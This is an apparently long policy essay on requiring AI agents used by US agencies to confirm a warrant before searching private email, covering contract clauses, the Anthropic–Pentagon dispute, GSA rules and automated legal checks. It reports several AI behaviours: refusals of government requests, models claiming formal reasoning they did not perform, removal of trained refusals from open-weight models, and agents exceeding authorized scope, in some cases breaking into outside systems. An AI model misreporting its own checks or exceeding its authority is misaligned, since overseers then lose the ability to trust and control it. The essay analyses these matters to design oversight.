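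FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that agencies don't have to retain commercial AI software that they haven't significantly modified. If the supplier later replaced the model and the agency had kept no copy, an inspector might be unable to repeat the legal check that allowed a search.

Agencies mostly decide for themselves what counts as a record, so an authorization mandate should classify the log as a record and set how long agencies must keep it.

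### What an authorization log should contain

For an email search, an inspector would need at least five entries.

| Entry | What the log would hold | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact instruction, with the time | A search that went beyond what the investigator requested |
| Identity | The investigator's verified login, and the version of the agent | Someone using a colleague's account, or a faulty update |
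| Authority cited | A copy of the warrant from the court's records | A warrant that had expired or covered a different account |
| Result | Which tests the warrant passed, and what the agent did next | A search that went ahead after a failed test |
| Override | Who let the search proceed anyway, and why | A supervisor who declares an emergency every week |

The log should contain the warrant itself, because a typed warrant number is little better proof than the approver's name that FBI agents type into their search program.

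The agent should also write the first entries before it opens the mailbox, and stop if it can't write them. Otherwise, if it crashed or lost its connection, it could have searched the mailbox without leaving a record.

An agent's log could look complete and still omit searches, so the inspector would need a separate count from the email system. If that system showed twelve opened mailboxes and the agent's log showed ten checks, the inspector would know to look for two more checks.

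Such a log would reveal whom the government was investigating, so a leak could warn suspects or embarrass innocent people. That risk is a good reason to restrict who can read the log, but not to leave the warrant out of it.

### Signal messages that deleted themselves

In March 2025, senior Trump administration officials used Signal, a private messaging app, to discuss planned airstrikes in Yemen. The public found out because the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic to the group chat. Waltz had set some of the messages to disappear after one week and others after four.

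American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued under the Federal Records Act in *American Oversight v. Hegseth*. Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington told the agencies to preserve messages from the days in question. The CIA later reported that its director's phone showed the chat's name and settings but none of its substance. In June 2025, Boasberg ruled that he could not remedy the loss of messages that had already disappeared, but he granted some relief to protect those that still existed.

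The officials already had a duty to keep records. Federal law gives an official who does public business on an unofficial messaging account 20 days to copy the messages to an official account. A message set to delete itself after a week can be gone well before that deadline. An authorization log could also be lost if the investigator or the agent were able to delete it, so the software should send each entry immediately to a system that neither of them controls.

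### First drafts of police reports in California

California's Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is much more specific about what police must keep. It covers reports that officers write with AI, often from body camera recordings. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings were used for the draft. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that the facts are correct.

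An agency following the federal guidance might treat the same draft as an intermediary record and destroy it once the final report was finished. California's rule lets a defense lawyer compare the two versions. If the draft said a suspect raised his hands and the final report said he reached for his waistband, the lawyer could ask the officer why the account changed.

The California law requires only record-keeping. If an officer entered a home without a warrant, the software could turn the footage into a neat report without anyone checking for a warrant. Even if the legislature required the software to check before writing the report, that would be too late to prevent the search.

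## Contract terms, and models the government builds or downloads itself

The federal memoranda leave agencies free to buy an AI agent that never checks for a warrant. An agency could require that check in its own contracts, but in 2026 the government mostly argued with suppliers about any-lawful-use terms, which don't require anyone to find out what the law permits before the system acts.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

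Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the four AI companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025. The Pentagon then sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The two sides also disagreed about how Claude behaved in practice. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, describes court records of Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov that could do more national security work but kept the two restrictions. A later disagreement about an overseas military operation made Pentagon officials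 more worried that Claude might not perform when they needed it.

Negotiations broke down in February 2026. On February 27, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on March 3. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that federal agencies can use, also ended its agreement with Anthropic, ExecutiveGov reported.

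OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with some limits. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This adds little to existing policy, since the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

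### Two lawsuits under two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The statute in the California case describes a supply chain risk as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticizing the government, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

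The D.C. case concerned the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers any person, hostile or not, who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology's operation. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to keep it from doing national security work. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

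The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its speech. They concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused the contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the statute did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "manipulate." A supplier that announces its limits before signing gives the buyer a chance to choose another supplier, while a saboteur doesn't. The majority reasonably answers that a commander who needs the software at a critical moment faces the same problem either way. But that could justify ending the contract without justifying a ban on other contractors' use of the product.

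On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, pointing out that Hegseth had announced the result four days before he issued the formal determination.

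On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore remains in force, but it doesn't cover the rest of the government.

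### Who should set the limits

Pentagon officials argued that commanders couldn't rely on a model if its maker's rules might stop it from carrying out a lawful mission. They didn't accuse Anthropic of secretly tampering with Claude. Supporters of the Pentagon can also make a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict the armed forces, but neither chooses an AI company's executives.

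Anthropic argued that today's best models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. It also feared that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

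Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons, because a manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails. Limits on surveillance are a political choice that Congress is better placed to make. But Congress hasn't set those limits, and a company that sells its product anyway is also making a choice about surveillance. An authorization mandate wouldn't settle the surveillance dispute, because an AI agent wouldn't need to check for a warrant if the law lets an agency buy location records without one.

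The government can also avoid a supplier's limits by changing suppliers. Anthropic has some leverage as long as its models are hard to replace. The former officials noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. But limits that depend on one company's lead could disappear when a rival releases a better model.

The D.C. ruling could affect companies that want to build an authorization check without being asked. Suppose a supplier sells an email-searching agent that refuses to open a mailbox until it finds a warrant. If an agency has a valid warrant that the tool can't find, it might complain that the supplier had restricted a lawful use. Under the majority's reasoning, the supplier's good motive wouldn't protect it from a designation. The supplier would be safer if the contract required the check, because the agency would struggle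 to argue that a feature it had ordered threatened its supply chain.

### GSA's contract clause

While the lawsuits continued, GSA was writing a standard AI clause for its contracts, numbered 552.239-7001. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose." Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had objected to a similar condition in its dispute with the Pentagon.

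GSA published a much narrower draft on June 17 and issued the final text on September 28.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and work described in the contract or order | Apparently the same as in June |
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned, but the supplier didn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights | The license terms no longer included the ban | The ban doesn't appear to have returned |
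| Conflicts with the supplier's own terms | The clause prevailed | GSA later clarified this rule | The clause prevails over terms of service and click-through agreements, with some limits |
| Open models | No separate rule, but a ban on all foreign AI components | Foreign open-source components allowed if they created no security or foreign-control risk | Separate definitions for fully open models, open-weight models and open-source components |

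The ban on refusals would have been the biggest obstacle to an authorization check. The March draft said an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies." Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that this would have limited filters and other guardrails beyond what the law requires. Since no law requires an AI agent to check for a warrant, a supplier that made its agent do so would arguably have been following a discretionary policy.

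An agency that wanted the check could have avoided the problem if its supplier agreed, because the March draft let the two change the license terms for a particular order. But the default terms would have favored AI agents that don't check for legal authority.

The June draft limited the license to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The license terms described in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) don't include the ban on refusals. The narrower license is better for an authorization mandate, because an agency that buys software to summarize public comments doesn't automatically get the right to use it on suspects' email. The agency could still buy an agent to search email, and neither draft would have required that agent to check for a warrant.

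GSA made further changes in response to more than 75 comments on the June draft. The final text covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. GSA also dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles." Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) focus on scope, ownership of data and software, and subcontractors. Neither indicates that GSA restored the lawful-purpose license.

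Several terms in the final text would help an agency supervise an authorization check if it added one:

- The agency can run its own automated tests of the model.
- It can suspend the model at any time. The earlier drafts tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.
- The supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, so it would probably have to report an update that disabled the check.
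- If the model works in steps, as an AI agent does, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail.

Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the first three, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the fourth.

GSA can easily change all of this because it issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts. The clause took effect on October 19 for new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, but until then it can withdraw the deviation. The clause applies only to GSA's own contracting, so the Pentagon doesn't have to include it in contracts it negotiates itself.

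### The gap in "any lawful use"

An any-lawful-use term limits the government. If an investigator used an AI agent to search a mailbox illegally, the search would fall outside the license as well as violate the Fourth Amendment. But someone would have to notice the illegal search before the term could be enforced.

The March draft would have required the supplier to follow "eyes off" procedures, which kept its staff from reviewing government data unless they needed to do so to provide the service or respond to an incident. This was a sensible way to protect investigations from curious employees, but it meant the supplier would rarely learn what an investigator had asked the agent to do. The draft's ban on refusals would have discouraged the supplier from building a check into the agent instead.

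The term left the agency to decide whether its own search was lawful. Many investigators would ask an agency lawyer before opening a mailbox, but the term did nothing about those who wouldn't. A bank could make a similar mistake by letting employees make "any authorized payment" without assigning anyone to check authorizations.

Replacing "lawful" with a list of permitted uses wouldn't solve the problem either. A contract might allow searches of email accounts "under a warrant," but the agent would still open the mailbox without one unless someone had designed it to check for the warrant first.

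### A clause that would require the check

An agency buying an email-searching agent could add five terms to its contract. The numbers below are only examples.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Before the system opens, searches or copies the contents of a private account, it shall complete an authorization check. |
| Evidence | The system shall retrieve the warrant from the issuing court's records and confirm that it is in force and covers the account and messages requested. A user's statement that a warrant exists is not evidence. If the system cannot complete the check, it shall not proceed. |
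| Log | Before proceeding, the system shall record the request, the warrant and the result where neither the user nor the contractor can alter them. The agency owns the log and shall keep it as a federal record. |
| Acceptance test | An independent tester shall submit 500 requests without a valid warrant and 500 with one. The agency shall not accept the system unless it refuses all of the first group and completes at least 98% of the second. The system shall pass again after any change that could affect the check. |
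| Remedy | If the system proceeds without a valid warrant, the agency shall suspend it and inform the inspector general within 72 hours. The contractor shall correct the fault at its own expense and receive no further payment until the system passes the test again. |

The contract would also need a procedure for emergencies and for the exceptions that let officers search without a warrant. Otherwise, the agent would refuse some lawful searches.

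The trigger depends on what the AI agent does because a rule about the wording of requests would be easy to evade. The FBI's filter let the bureau's agents read one American's messages without doing anything the program recognized as a search. An investigator might likewise ask an AI agent for "background on the suspect" without mentioning email. Under the proposed wording, the AI agent would have to check for legal authority as soon as it tried to open the suspect's mailbox.

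The contract should state who owns the authorization log, because GSA's definitions leave this open to dispute. According to Mondaq, GSA's final clause excludes metadata and logs from "Data Outputs," one of the two kinds of data that belong to the government. A supplier might therefore claim that the authorization log is just a technical record of its own system. The agency's own clause would override the supplier's standard terms only if the agency gave it the same priority as GSA's clause.

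The acceptance test needs both halves, because an agent that refused every request would pass the first half and be useless. The second half addresses the Pentagon's complaint about reliability by making the supplier show that the agent performs authorized searches. With a 98% pass mark, the agent could fail on ten of the 500 valid requests, and a person could then examine the warrant and release the search.

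Even a perfect score on the first half doesn't prove the check always works. If the tests resemble real requests and the results are independent, zero failures in 500 tests rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.6%. At that rate, the agent would carry out 60 of every 10,000 searches requested without a warrant. With zero failures in 5,000 tests, the limit would fall to about 0.06%. Software can easily generate these requests, so an agency has little reason to run only 500.

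The tester should also vary who makes the request and whose account it concerns, to catch a model that checks for legal authority only in some cases. The test should include forged and expired warrants, and periods when the court's records are offline.

The proposed remedy is stricter than GSA's because it makes suspension automatic and stops payment, which gives the supplier a reason to find faults before the agency does. GSA's clause allows the government to suspend a model but doesn't require it to. It also limits what a supplier must pay toward decommissioning a system after termination for cause to 25% of the affected order.

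The agency itself enforces any such clause, so if its leaders want the illegal search, they can ignore the breach or agree with the supplier to remove the clause. The person whose email the agency reads usually can't enforce a contract between the agency and the supplier. Notifying the inspector general helps, and a supplier that falsely certified the check might be liable under the False Claims Act, but neither gives that person the right to insist on the check.

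### Models without a seller

Contract terms don't help if the agency runs the model itself. The FBI, for example, could change its own "Query Assistant" without asking a supplier. Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab, has been training its own language models for scientific research. The Army has built a chatbot called CamoGPT, reportedly using open-weight models on military systems.

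An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. The Army can download such a model, run it on its own computers and keep its requests secret from the maker. It doesn't have to train a model from scratch or persuade the maker to sign a contract term allowing any lawful use.

Some agency systems combine companies' models with software the government writes itself. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that tracks its deviations, encourages readers to compare old and new rules with AI tools and links to a chat service on GSA's website. GSA built that service but has used companies' models in it. A contract can bind those companies but not the GSA staff who write the surrounding software. If that software determines which databases the model can open, the most important part of an authorization check may be outside the companies' control.

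Open-weight models can come with license conditions, but these are a weak substitute for a contract. Many popular models have permissive licenses that allow almost any use. A developer with a stricter license might never find out that an agency had broken it. Even if the developer did find out, US law generally limits copyright owners to money damages when the federal government infringes, so a court wouldn't order the agency to stop.

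Suppliers also objected to a requirement in GSA's June draft that contractors pass certain duties to the companies that developed the models they used. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Someone who publishes a model online may have no relationship with the contractor using it. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia worried that the draft could exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship."

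The final clause largely adopts that approach. Contractors must pass duties to subcontractors that handle government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a model counts as fully open only if its design, weights, code and training data are all available for inspection. For these models and for open-source components, contractors don't have to pass down the rules on foreign origin and control. Open-weight models don't get this exception if their developers keep the training data and code private.

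A contract can therefore still require an authorization check when a company runs an open-weight model for the government, because the company controls the system and wants to be paid, even if it didn't train the model. Contract terms leave a gap when government staff run the model themselves. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), GSA's clause concerns the delivery of AI models, not their use.

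GSA's clause also leaves out most systems that contractors use internally. An agency could hire a company to investigate a suspect and get back only a written report. If the company searched the suspect's email with its own AI agent, and the government never had access to that agent, the clause generally wouldn't apply. The Fourth Amendment might still apply, because the company would be acting for the government, but the company would have no contractual duty to make the agent look for a warrant.

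The best open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed models, though they seem to lag by months rather than years. That gap could matter for finding software vulnerabilities or planning a complicated operation, but it matters much less for sorting a mailbox by date and picking out messages about money. An agency that wanted to avoid a supplier's restrictions might gladly accept a slightly weaker model.

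Whoever holds a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it, so safety training doesn't close this gap. An agency might remove refusals for a good reason, such as studying extremist messages that the original model refused to read. The altered model might also be more likely to carry out searches without legal authority.

### A statute that covers every model

A statute could put the duty on the agency that uses the AI system. For the email search, it might bar federal agencies from using an AI system to open a private account unless the system has first confirmed that a valid warrant or a listed exception covers the search. The statute would apply equally to Claude, CamoGPT and a model that an investigator downloaded.

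Some laws already regulate how the government uses software, regardless of how it got the software. The EU's ban on live facial recognition applies to the police whether they bought the software or wrote it. The FBI has to follow the rules on US-person queries in every program it uses to search Section 702 data. Congress would only have to extend this approach, which now requires officials to have approval, by also requiring the system to confirm that they have it.

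| | Contract clause | Statute governing use |
|---|---|---|
| Model bought from a company | Covered if the agency includes the clause | Covered |
| Open-weight model run by a contractor | Covered if the contract requires the check | Covered if the statute includes work done for the agency |
| Open-weight model run by agency staff | Not covered | Covered |
| Model trained by the agency | Not covered | Covered |
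| Technical detail | Easy to tailor to one system | Hard to keep up to date |

The last row is a good reason to use both legislation and contract terms. Congress could require the check, and each contract could specify the court records the agent must use and the tests it must pass. For models with no seller, the agency would have to publish equivalent specifications and submit the system to the same independent tester. Otherwise, it could avoid the tests by building its own agent.

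The statute should cover any AI system that an agency uses or has someone else use on its behalf. If it covered only systems that an agency "procures," it would repeat the gap in GSA's clause, and if it covered only the agency's own systems, officials could avoid it by asking a contractor to run the search.

Agency staff could still break the law by running an altered model on an unregistered computer. A statute can't make that model check for a warrant, but Congress could require the systems that hold the data to refuse access to any AI agent that hasn't passed the test. A private email provider could insist on seeing the warrant before releasing any messages. The investigator's choice of model would then matter much less.

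## Turning a legal precondition into a check that software can run

The contract wording in the previous section requires an AI agent to confirm that a warrant is in force and covers the account. Software can check with almost perfect accuracy whether a court issued a particular warrant, and it can often determine whether the warrant covers a search. It is much less reliable at assessing whether the court should have issued the warrant.

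### Genuine, applicable and valid

A program that checks a warrant faces three questions, each harder than the one before:

- **Is the warrant genuine?** A digital signature answers this. The court signs the warrant with a secret key, and anyone can test the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes a date or one letter of the account name, the test fails. The signature still matches after a court withdraws a warrant, so the program also needs a revocation list, where the court records its withdrawals.
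- **Does it cover this search?** The program compares the request with the warrant's limits. This is easy for accounts and dates. It is harder for a limit such as "messages about the fraud," because someone has to interpret the messages to know which ones qualify.
- **Is it legally valid?** Someone has to judge whether the evidence amounted to probable cause and whether the description was specific enough. Unless another court has already ruled on the warrant, a program has no record to look up.

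Other legal preconditions, such as the Insurrection Act proclamation discussed earlier, raise the same three questions.

### A warrant as data

A scanned warrant is easy to forge and hard for a program to read reliably. The alternative is a record with a separate field for each fact. This idea goes back at least to *Lawful Interception (LI); eWarrant Interface* (2012), a report from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. ETSI's current standard, *Lawful Interception (LI); Interface for warrant information* (2026), defines how authorities and communications companies can exchange warrants electronically. It has fields for the legal basis, the period of validity, the company that must act, and who approved the warrant and when.

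Another field gives the warrant's status, such as approved, rejected, suspended, cancelled or expired. Only the system that receives a warrant can set this field, so an investigator's software can't mark its own request as approved. But ETSI leaves the approval process to national law, so a country could adopt the standard and still let a police chief approve searches.

The standard also has a free-text field for information that fits nowhere else, and ETSI warns that software may not be able to process what people write there. If a judge used that field to exclude messages between the suspect and his lawyer, a simple program would fail to apply that limit.

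For the email search, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuing court | A named federal district court and magistrate judge |
| Offense | Wire fraud |
| Account | J. Moran's account with a named email provider |
| Items | Messages sent or received from January 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| Start and expiry | December 1 to December 14, 2026 |
| Status | Approved |
| Signature | The court's digital signature, covering the issued warrant |

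### Three requests

The rule itself is short:

```
BEFORE opening a private account:
  fetch the warrant from the court's records
  IF there is no warrant                            -> REFUSE
  IF the court's signature does not match           -> REFUSE
  IF the status is not "approved"                   -> REFUSE
  IF today is before the start or after the expiry  -> REFUSE
  IF the account differs from the warrant's account -> REFUSE
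  IF the request goes beyond the warrant's items    -> REFUSE
  OTHERWISE write the log entry, then run the search
```

On December 3, the investigator asks for Moran's messages from March 2026. The request passes every test, and the agent retrieves those messages.

The next day she asks for his messages from March 2025 through March 2026. The account is correct and the warrant is still in force, but the agent refuses because ten of the thirteen months fall before January 1, 2026. She can narrow her request or ask the court for a broader warrant.

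Suppose the judge signed the warrant even though the sworn statement behind it said only that Moran had bought an expensive car, which is hardly probable cause to suspect fraud. The investigator's request for the March 2026 messages would still pass, because none of the tests covers the evidence.

A warrant can set limits that software can check and still be found unconstitutional. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had a warrant for Google's location data on phones within 150 meters of a credit union, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after. Software could easily have compared a request with those limits, but a federal trial court found that the warrant itself "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether it was valid (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking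 sweep of cellphone location data*).

The trial court still let prosecutors use the evidence, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. If the law generally lets officers trust a judge's decision, it seems reasonable to let an AI agent do so too.

*Chatrie* also shows that someone has to update the list of acts that require a warrant as the law changes. A panel of the appeals court had held that obtaining Chatrie's location data wasn't a search. Software based on that ruling would have let police request such data without a warrant. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that obtaining the data was a search, so the software would have needed an update that day.

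### Electronic warrants in Utah

Utah already has an electronic warrant system. An officer submits a request online, and the system alerts the judge on duty by phone, according to the Libertas Institute, an advocacy group. A prosecutor or police supervisor sometimes screens the request first, but the law doesn't require it.

The system records to the second when the officer submits a request, when the judge opens it, when the judge decides, and when the officer serves the warrant. These records contain most of what a program would need to confirm that a warrant exists, but confirming what the warrant covers would be harder. Researchers who studied the system received the approved warrants as PDF files and had to use text-processing software and machine learning to extract details such as the judge's name and the type of crime.

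*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) covers about 33,500 warrant applications from 2017 to 2020. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one in ten warrants within a minute. They eventually approved 98% of applications that were not withdrawn. Some judges approved almost everything, while others approved less than 80%. Several officers said they often held an application until a more favorable judge was on duty.

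These figures don't prove that judges approved many bad warrants. Officers learn what judges expect, and de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many applications deserved approval. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

Some individual warrants are troubling, however. One let police take DNA from two people after officers found a stolen gun under a car seat. The officer may have wanted to compare their DNA with traces on the gun, but the application didn't explain the connection. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a search of "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector." The warrant didn't identify the owner, apparently because the judge reused the fields that the officer had filled in. A program that checked phones against that description would have accepted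 any phone that matched it, including a stranger's.

An authorization check therefore can't be more reliable than the approval it looks for. AI could also make hasty review more common, since an agent that drafts plausible applications in seconds could send judges many more of them. Courts could use the timestamps to identify hasty reviews. If a judge approved a long application in under a minute, the system could send it to a second judge to read before the search. A quick approval isn't necessarily wrong, but a second reading would be an easy way to find some of the mistakes that the agent's own check can't detect.

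### Writing the law as code

Sometimes an agent has no document to look up. For example, police may not need a warrant if the account holder consents to the search. A program has to apply the general rule and then determine whether an exception changes the result.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko created a programming language for this purpose, which they describe in *Catala* (2021). They based it on default logic, in which a rule has the form *a : b / c*. If *a* is true, and *b* is consistent with everything the program has on record, then *c* follows. For the email search:

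- *a* is "the agent wants to open a private account";
- *b* is "no exception applies";
- *c* is "the agent needs a warrant."

If the program has a record of Moran's consent, *b* no longer fits the facts, so *c* doesn't follow. Catala also lets programmers rank rules by priority, so they could add a higher-ranking rule that ignores consent that officers obtained through threats, without rewriting the rest.

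The default result matters when data is missing. Under this rule, the program requires a warrant if the consent form is missing from the database. If the programmer had instead written that the agent may open any account unless something forbids it, the program would have treated missing data as permission to search.

Much of the evidence on turning laws into code comes from taxes and benefits, where statutes specify ages, dates and amounts. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a Catala program for family benefits that matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another project that turns laws into code. These results are encouraging, but nobody has similarly reduced probable cause to a formula.

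The paper also points out a weakness in earlier tests, which mostly compared legal code with the government's own software or with other calculators. Two programs can give the same answer and both be wrong about the law. In Los Angeles, the Pentagon believed in a "constitutional exception" that a judge later rejected. If the Pentagon had written that exception into an AI agent's rules, the agent would have passed a test against the Pentagon's own list.

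### Language models that read the law

Language models could do some of this programming. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code had valid syntax, meaning it followed Catala's grammar. This figure doesn't measure whether the code stated the law correctly.

Code that runs can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes asking a language model to turn four rule-like statements into code. The code for three of them ran and looked plausible but had the wrong meaning. One of the three contained a check that was always true. With that error, software enforcing an authorization mandate would approve every search. The trial was tiny and used a model from January 2024, and newer models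 should do better. The paper advises letting the model write a draft and then having people test it on cases where they know the correct answer, which still seems right.

A larger experiment tested whether models can tell what a legal text establishes, a task close to judging whether a warrant covers a search. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each paired with a statement, and asked them to decide whether the clause proved the statement, contradicted it or left the question open. In some methods, the model first translated both texts into formal logic, and then either the model gave the answer or a separate program called a solver calculated it.

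| How the answer was reached | Accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accuracy of the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the text and answered | 63.1% | 55.9% to 68.4% |
| The model translated the text into logic, then answered | 83.0% | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| The model translated the text into logic, and the solver answered | 74.5% | 42.1% to 60.3% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%. The task is also hard for people, since two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

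The solver was the safest method for an authorization check, though not the most accurate. The most dangerous mistake would be to treat a warrant as covering a search when its text leaves that open. Claude made the equivalent mistake on 20.3% of the questions when it answered directly and on 8.9% when it translated the text first. With the solver, the rate fell to 3.9% because the solver couldn't fill gaps in the text with its own assumptions, though it still depended on Claude's translation.

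Wang and colleagues also found that all five models sometimes presented an answer as the result of formal reasoning they had not done. Stronger models have come out since, and the study used contracts rather than warrants, but an agency still shouldn't accept an agent's statement that it ran a check. A separate system should run the check and record the result.

Models may be more useful for predicting how courts would rule, which is how O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using them. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Following precedent regardless of sympathy is probably a good trait in software that checks for legal authority,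 though one simulated case can't show how often such a model would be wrong about real searches.

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner still wants a person to decide close cases so that others can argue about the decision. A suspect can appeal a judge's reasoning, and voters can criticize it. This suggests that an authorization mandate should use a language model to find doubtful requests and have a person decide them.

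### Why most refusals could be wrong

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if unauthorized requests are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that government agents receive 1,000,000 requests a year and 0.5% of them lack legal authority. The checker catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 2% of the rest.

| | Checker refuses | Checker allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request lacks authority | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
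| Request has authority | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 24,650 refusals are correct, or about 19%. Investigators would soon learn that the checker is usually wrong when it stops them, and supervisors might start to override it without reviewing the case. Having a person review each refusal for three minutes would take more than 1,200 hours a year. That is less than one full-time job, so an agency could staff it, but three minutes may not be enough for a difficult case.

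Lowering the false refusal rate would make the checker's refusals much more reliable. If it wrongly stopped 0.1% of authorized requests instead of 2%, it would make 995 false refusals, and about 83% of its refusals would be correct. A program that only compares signatures, accounts and dates might achieve that rate if the court's records are accurate. A language model that interprets vague descriptions probably wouldn't, so an agency should report error rates separately for the two kinds of check.

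The 250 missed requests may be a bigger problem than they look, because people who want an illegal search can try again. If a checker had an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt, someone who tried 14 times would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. A program that compares dates will refuse the same wrong dates every time, but a language model might give a different answer if someone rewords the request. The system should therefore count repeated refusals and alert an inspector.

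### Inside the model or in front of the data

A developer could train an AI agent to look for a warrant or tell it to do so in written instructions. An agency could instead put the check in a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the mailbox. The gateway would hold the password or access key, so the agent couldn't open the mailbox by itself. Funds-control software can already work this way when it rejects a contract that an account can't cover.

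Training alone isn't enough to keep an agent within its legal authority. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorized scope during tests, in some cases by breaking into outside organizations' systems. An agent that ignores the limits of a security test might also ignore a rule about warrants.

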